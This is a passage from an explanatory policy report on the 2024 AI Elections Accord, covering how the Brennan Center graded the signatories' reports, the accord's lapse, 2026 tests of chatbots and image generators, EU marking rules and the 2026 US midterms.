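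| Sharing detection | Share best practices and explore ways to share tools or signals | Warner: share detection methods or classifiers through trusted channels; run rapid-response channels for journalists and civil society; keep a public database of violating media |

**Public reporting.** From the figures that the Santa Clara Principles ask companies to publish, a reader could work out how often users won their appeals, which gives some idea of how often the company had acted wrongly. The principles also encourage periodic external audits. They are a limited model for the accord, however, because counts of removed posts don't show how many fakes a platform missed. The principles were also written with social media in mind, so an image generator would need other measures, such as how many requests it refused.

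The principles are also voluntary, and their drafters didn't intend them as a template for regulation. But they weaken the argument that companies as different as the accord's signatories could agree only on loose wording. Twelve companies endorsed the principles after the 2018 launch, including Meta, Google, Twitter and GitHub, which all later signed the accord or became companies that did. That first version was less detailed, though, and endorsing it didn't prove that a company followed it.

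**Marking AI media.** An outsider could test compliance with Warner's version by making a picture and checking it for a visible watermark. Such a watermark also helps people who have no software for reading metadata, although someone can crop it out. But Warner's wording may be too broad. The accord covers only realistic AI output, whereas he wrote "any media created using your products" and sent the letter to makers of editing software such as Adobe and Canva. Taken literally, his wording could require a prominent mark on a poster for a school play, unless the word "relevant" lets companies exempt it.

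Warner's request about resellers would help close the accord's gap on enterprise models. He asked developers to require marking in their licences, so a business that builds a public app on such a model would be contractually required to mark the app's output. In 2024 he had only asked the signatories whether their licences included such a term.

**Sharing detection tools.** Warner asked developers to let verified news and civil society organizations use their detection tools to check suspicious media. This access was still needed in 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that when Brennan Center researchers tested popular chatbots, most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even items they had generated themselves. A reporter who receives a suspicious recording just before an election therefore can't rely on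 a chatbot to check it.

The public database would have done more for accountability. Outsiders could have seen which fakes a platform had caught, looked for copies it had left up, and compared its decisions with its rules. It might also have exposed new people to old fakes, and Warner asked for privacy and safety features to limit further harm to the people depicted.

Even Warner asked only that platforms set and enforce clear rules on manipulated media, not that they adopt a general ban. Much like the accord, this left the content of those rules to each company. He didn't specify a response time for the "rapid-response" channels or any figures that companies would have to publish. The 24 groups behind the June 2026 letter went further. They wanted platforms to remove violating content quickly and consistently, and to publish enforcement figures before and after the November elections, broken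 down by detection method, rule broken and language.

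## Did the companies keep the commitments, and what followed?

Some companies clearly did part of what they had promised, but outsiders can't tell how well the signatories as a group kept the commitments. The fullest attempt to find out is the study the Brennan Center published in February 2025, six weeks after the commitments lapsed. The Center graded all 27 signatories on their own accounts of their work, which it accepted as true. The grades therefore measure how well the companies reported, which can be quite different from how well they behaved.

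### How the grading worked

The Center looked at three opportunities for signatories to report on their progress. In May 2024, Warner wrote to 26 of the companies asking how they were carrying out the accord, and his office published the replies. In September 2024, the accord's website carried a progress update that any signatory could contribute to. In December 2024, the Center asked all 27 signatories for anything they hadn't already reported, and 12 answered.

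On each occasion, the Center gave a company one of three ratings for each commitment:

- "Met" meant that the company claimed specific actions across the full breadth of the commitment.
- "Partially met" meant that it offered relevant evidence but too little detail, or covered only part of the commitment.
- "Not met" meant that it reported no progress or didn't mention the subject.

A "not met" rating shows only that a company reported nothing about a commitment, so a company could receive one while doing the work it had pledged. According to the Brennan Center's appendix on its methods, 65.5% of these ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report at all on that occasion. The rest went to companies whose reports skipped the commitment.

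The Center marked a commitment "not applicable" if a company said it didn't apply, or if the company's products gave it no reasonable way to fulfil the commitment. Arm, the chip designer, got this mark on four of the eight commitments. The Center also excused Zefr from the first occasion, because Warner's office never contacted the company, and TrueMedia from the last, because it was closing down.

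The rule seems to have worked unevenly. NetApp sells data storage and probably had no online platform to search for fakes. But it didn't reply to anyone, so it never claimed an exemption, and the Center rated it "not met" on everything. The clearest difference between NetApp and Arm is that Arm replied to its letters, though someone comparing the two might conclude that Arm had behaved much better.

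For the final scores, the Center used each company's best rating from the three occasions. That was generous, since a company could ignore two requests without lowering its score if it answered the third well.

### What the companies reported

Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, got the best response, perhaps because his position made his letter harder to ignore. Of the 26 companies he wrote to, 22 (about 85%) gave him some information; Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota sent nothing. Fewer than half of the companies contributed to the progress update on the accord's website, and fewer than half answered the Center.

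The companies that did report addressed an average of only 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three occasions. Even in their replies to Warner, who set no length limit, the average was only 75%. The Center singled out six companies for reporting on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The table gives the final scores of eight signatories, counted from the Brennan Center's scoring sheet.

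| Company | Occasions used (of 3) | Met | Partially met | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| LG AI Research | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| NetApp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

LG AI Research answered every request but did not get good marks. It told Warner that it offered AI education to more than 30,000 students, but the graders saw no sign that the lessons dealt with election fakes. It also cited an ethics course with UNESCO that wasn't due to start until 2026.

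Meta's scores show how closely the ratings followed what a company wrote in its reports. Its reply to Warner didn't mention assessing its models for election risks, so the Center rated it "not met" on commitment 2. In the September update, Meta mentioned extensive red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses), and its rating rose to "partially met". The ratings don't show whether Meta started that work over the summer or had been doing it all along and only then reported it.

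Microsoft did not mention such assessments on any of the three occasions and finished with a "not met" on commitment 2, as did Adobe, IBM and LG AI Research. This gap is more serious than most because assessing models is one of the few promises in the accord that required a company to act. But it doesn't prove that any of the four broke the promise. Large AI developers routinely test their models, and Microsoft, at least, more likely left the subject out of its replies than failed to do the assessments.

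Other companies mentioned a subject without giving details. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but described no specific mechanism or action. Stability AI cited its membership in the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes provenance signals, as evidence that it was working with other companies. Answers like these account for many of the "partially met" ratings.

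### How much the grades can bear

Google's perfect score also deserves some caution. In December 2024, Google mostly referred the Center back to its September update. The graders had rated that update "partially met" on public awareness, but they rated the December reply "met" even though it only cited the update. This inconsistency didn't change the final score, because Google's reply to Warner had already earned full marks on that commitment.

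The Center also describes one of Google's main claims in two ways. According to its brief, Google contributed €25 million to the Global Fact Check Fund, which supports fact-checking organisations. Its appendix instead lists the €25 million as going to media literacy programmes, with separate support for the fund. The scoring sheet agrees with the appendix, so the brief is probably wrong. The error doesn't affect the ratings, but it is awkward because the Center chose this example to illustrate good reporting. An auditor with access to Google's accounts would have caught it.

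Outsiders could check some of the companies' claims. McAfee told Warner that it was developing a detector for cloned voices, and by the September update it had released one. LinkedIn said it automatically labelled posts that carried C2PA metadata, which anyone with a suitable file and an account could test. Amazon had put invisible watermarks in pictures from its Titan image generator and offered a tool to detect them, although the tool recognised only Titan's output. These products and labels are reasonable evidence that the companies kept parts of commitments 1 and 3.

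But many of the reported figures measured only effort. Microsoft reported 150 training sessions with 4,700 participants, and a public awareness campaign that people outside the United States had seen 350 million times. This work easily satisfies a promise to support public awareness, but the figures don't show whether participants became better at recognising fakes or whether Microsoft's own tools produced fewer of them.

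The companies' replies gave the least detail about sharing between companies. Warner had asked about a common database of election fakes, and Microsoft cited arrangements for exchanging digital fingerprints of child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Those arrangements suggest that a shared database is technically feasible, but neither covers elections. Election fakes are also harder to define, because the same clip may be deceptive in one post and part of a news report in another. The accord asked the companies only to explore the idea, so they could keep their commitment without building a database.

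The Center concluded overall that the lack of compulsory reporting let companies enjoy the goodwill of signing without having to account for what they did next. It proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts supervising the auditors. Under this arrangement, auditors would not depend on the companies they examined for their next contract, as they would if each company commissioned its own audits. The Center also wanted civil society groups to help draft the text.

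The Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. This is weak evidence that the accord worked, because the companies' existing rules might explain the outcome, or voters might have been harder to fool than people expected. The signatories collected no common figures that could separate these explanations.

### No renewal

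The signatories don't appear to have renewed the accord. In November 2025, the Munich Security Conference's page about it still listed 27 "current signatories" and described the conference as their coordinator, but announced no new term or commitments. The title still referred to the 2024 elections.

The conference kept the discussion going for a while. Signatories met high-level decision-makers at its Munich Leaders Meeting in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. In February 2025, the conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections, with 25 participants from technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. The Center published its grades at about the same time. The companies therefore had a list of weaknesses and an obvious opportunity to sign a better agreement, but the conference reported no promises from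 the roundtable.

TrueMedia, a non-profit signatory that ran a deepfake detector, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would shut the detector down and release the technology as open source. It ceased operations a week later. Microsoft had cited its partnership with TrueMedia when it reported on its efforts to give governments, journalists and civil society free detection tools. Other developers could still use the code, but reporters could no longer use TrueMedia's service to check suspicious clips.

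Civil society groups had a new reason for urgency when they asked companies in June 2026 to commit or recommit to the accord. In their letter, which Verified Voting published, they wrote that changes to election law and the redrawing of many districts had left voters confused about where and how to vote. This confusion makes false voting information more plausible, and such information was half of what the accord's definition covered.

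### Tests of the tools in 2026

The February 2025 study relied on what companies wrote. In 2026, Brennan Center researchers tested the products directly. Their tests give much better evidence of how companies behaved, but only for the tools the researchers chose and after the accord had expired. Between February and August, they asked popular chatbots about widespread falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. They also tested whether AI tools would produce images to support false claims and whether chatbots could recognise AI-made media.

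Ahmed reported that the chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories. The same companies' safeguards on images were much weaker. In October, Ahmed and Doyle reran the spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements from only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026).

The contrast seems odd, since a model that can explain why a fraud claim is false should be able to recognise a request to illustrate it. One possible explanation is that image requests often contain no claim. Someone can ask for a picture of a person carrying a box of ballots and add the lie later in a caption. Blocking all such requests would also block ordinary illustrations for news stories and civics lessons. This makes some failures understandable, but it doesn't explain why one developer improved within months while the others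 didn't.

These tests don't show whether the accord succeeded. A company could have assessed its image model in 2024, as commitment 2 required, and released a more permissive one in 2026 without breaking any promise. The researchers also measured what the tools would make on request, not how many fakes reached voters.

Most chatbots fail to recognise AI-made media, even their own, and this bears more directly on the accord's methods. Ahmed gave part of the reason in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, published by the Brennan Center in October 2026: California now requires AI-generated images to include digital labels, but most chatbots don't look for them. If a label is present and intact, checking for it is far easier than judging from the pixels whether a picture is real. Developers had attached the labels, or had to, without making the chatbots that many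 people would ask check for them.

The accord had the same gap. It mentioned reading other companies' provenance signals only as an example under commitment 3, which applied to platforms where people post content. No signatory promised that its chatbot would look for these signals when a user uploaded a picture and asked if it was real.

### Marking becomes a legal duty

Like California's law, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of commitment 1 into a legal obligation. The text adopted in 2024 requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, using methods that are as reliable as is technically feasible. A business or public body that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. The Act set August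 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

The European wording keeps commitment 1c's allowance for technical limits but drops "working toward". It also covers text, which the accord left out, and applies whether or not a company signed the accord. A developer such as Midjourney, which did not sign, has the same duty as Google if it offers its generator in the EU. The duty covers only marking, so it doesn't require platforms to search for unmarked fakes. Someone who runs an open model at home can still try to remove the mark.

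### The 2026 midterms

The companies approached the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 without a joint text, but the leading AI developers still set up election "war rooms", teams that watch for trouble around polling day (Newton, 2026, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*). Newton called this an old playbook, since social media companies had used such teams in earlier elections.

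In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operators had placed almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Commitment 6 was meant to encourage this kind of disclosure, but it had lapsed by the time OpenAI published the report. The accord wouldn't have covered the articles even in 2024, because they were text.

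Meta drew criticism for rolling back its election safeguards. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin of California led a group of 18 lawmakers who wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They feared that the rollback would leave voters more exposed to deepfakes and other deceptive content, according to Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). The Brennan Center had given Meta six "met" ratings for its work in 2024. Even if Meta deserved all six, the accord gave it no reason to keep the measures in place after that year.

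Warner made the bluntest accusation. On 21 October, he told Virginia reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest technology companies, accusing them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). This was probably the letter that Senator Alex Padilla announced that day in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In it, Padilla, Warner and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle urged technology chief executives to "enhance--not reduce" their election security work in the final days before the vote.

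If Warner meant the accord, he overstated it, since it required neither removal nor labels. Its commitments had also expired almost 22 months earlier. His charge has some support where image generators are concerned, because the Brennan Center retested six companies' tools that month and five showed no real improvement. But those tests didn't measure whether platforms removed or labelled the fakes that people posted, which was the subject of his accusation. Settling that would require the platforms' own figures on what they found, what they did about it and how quickly. Warner had been asking the companies about their enforcement since May 2024.
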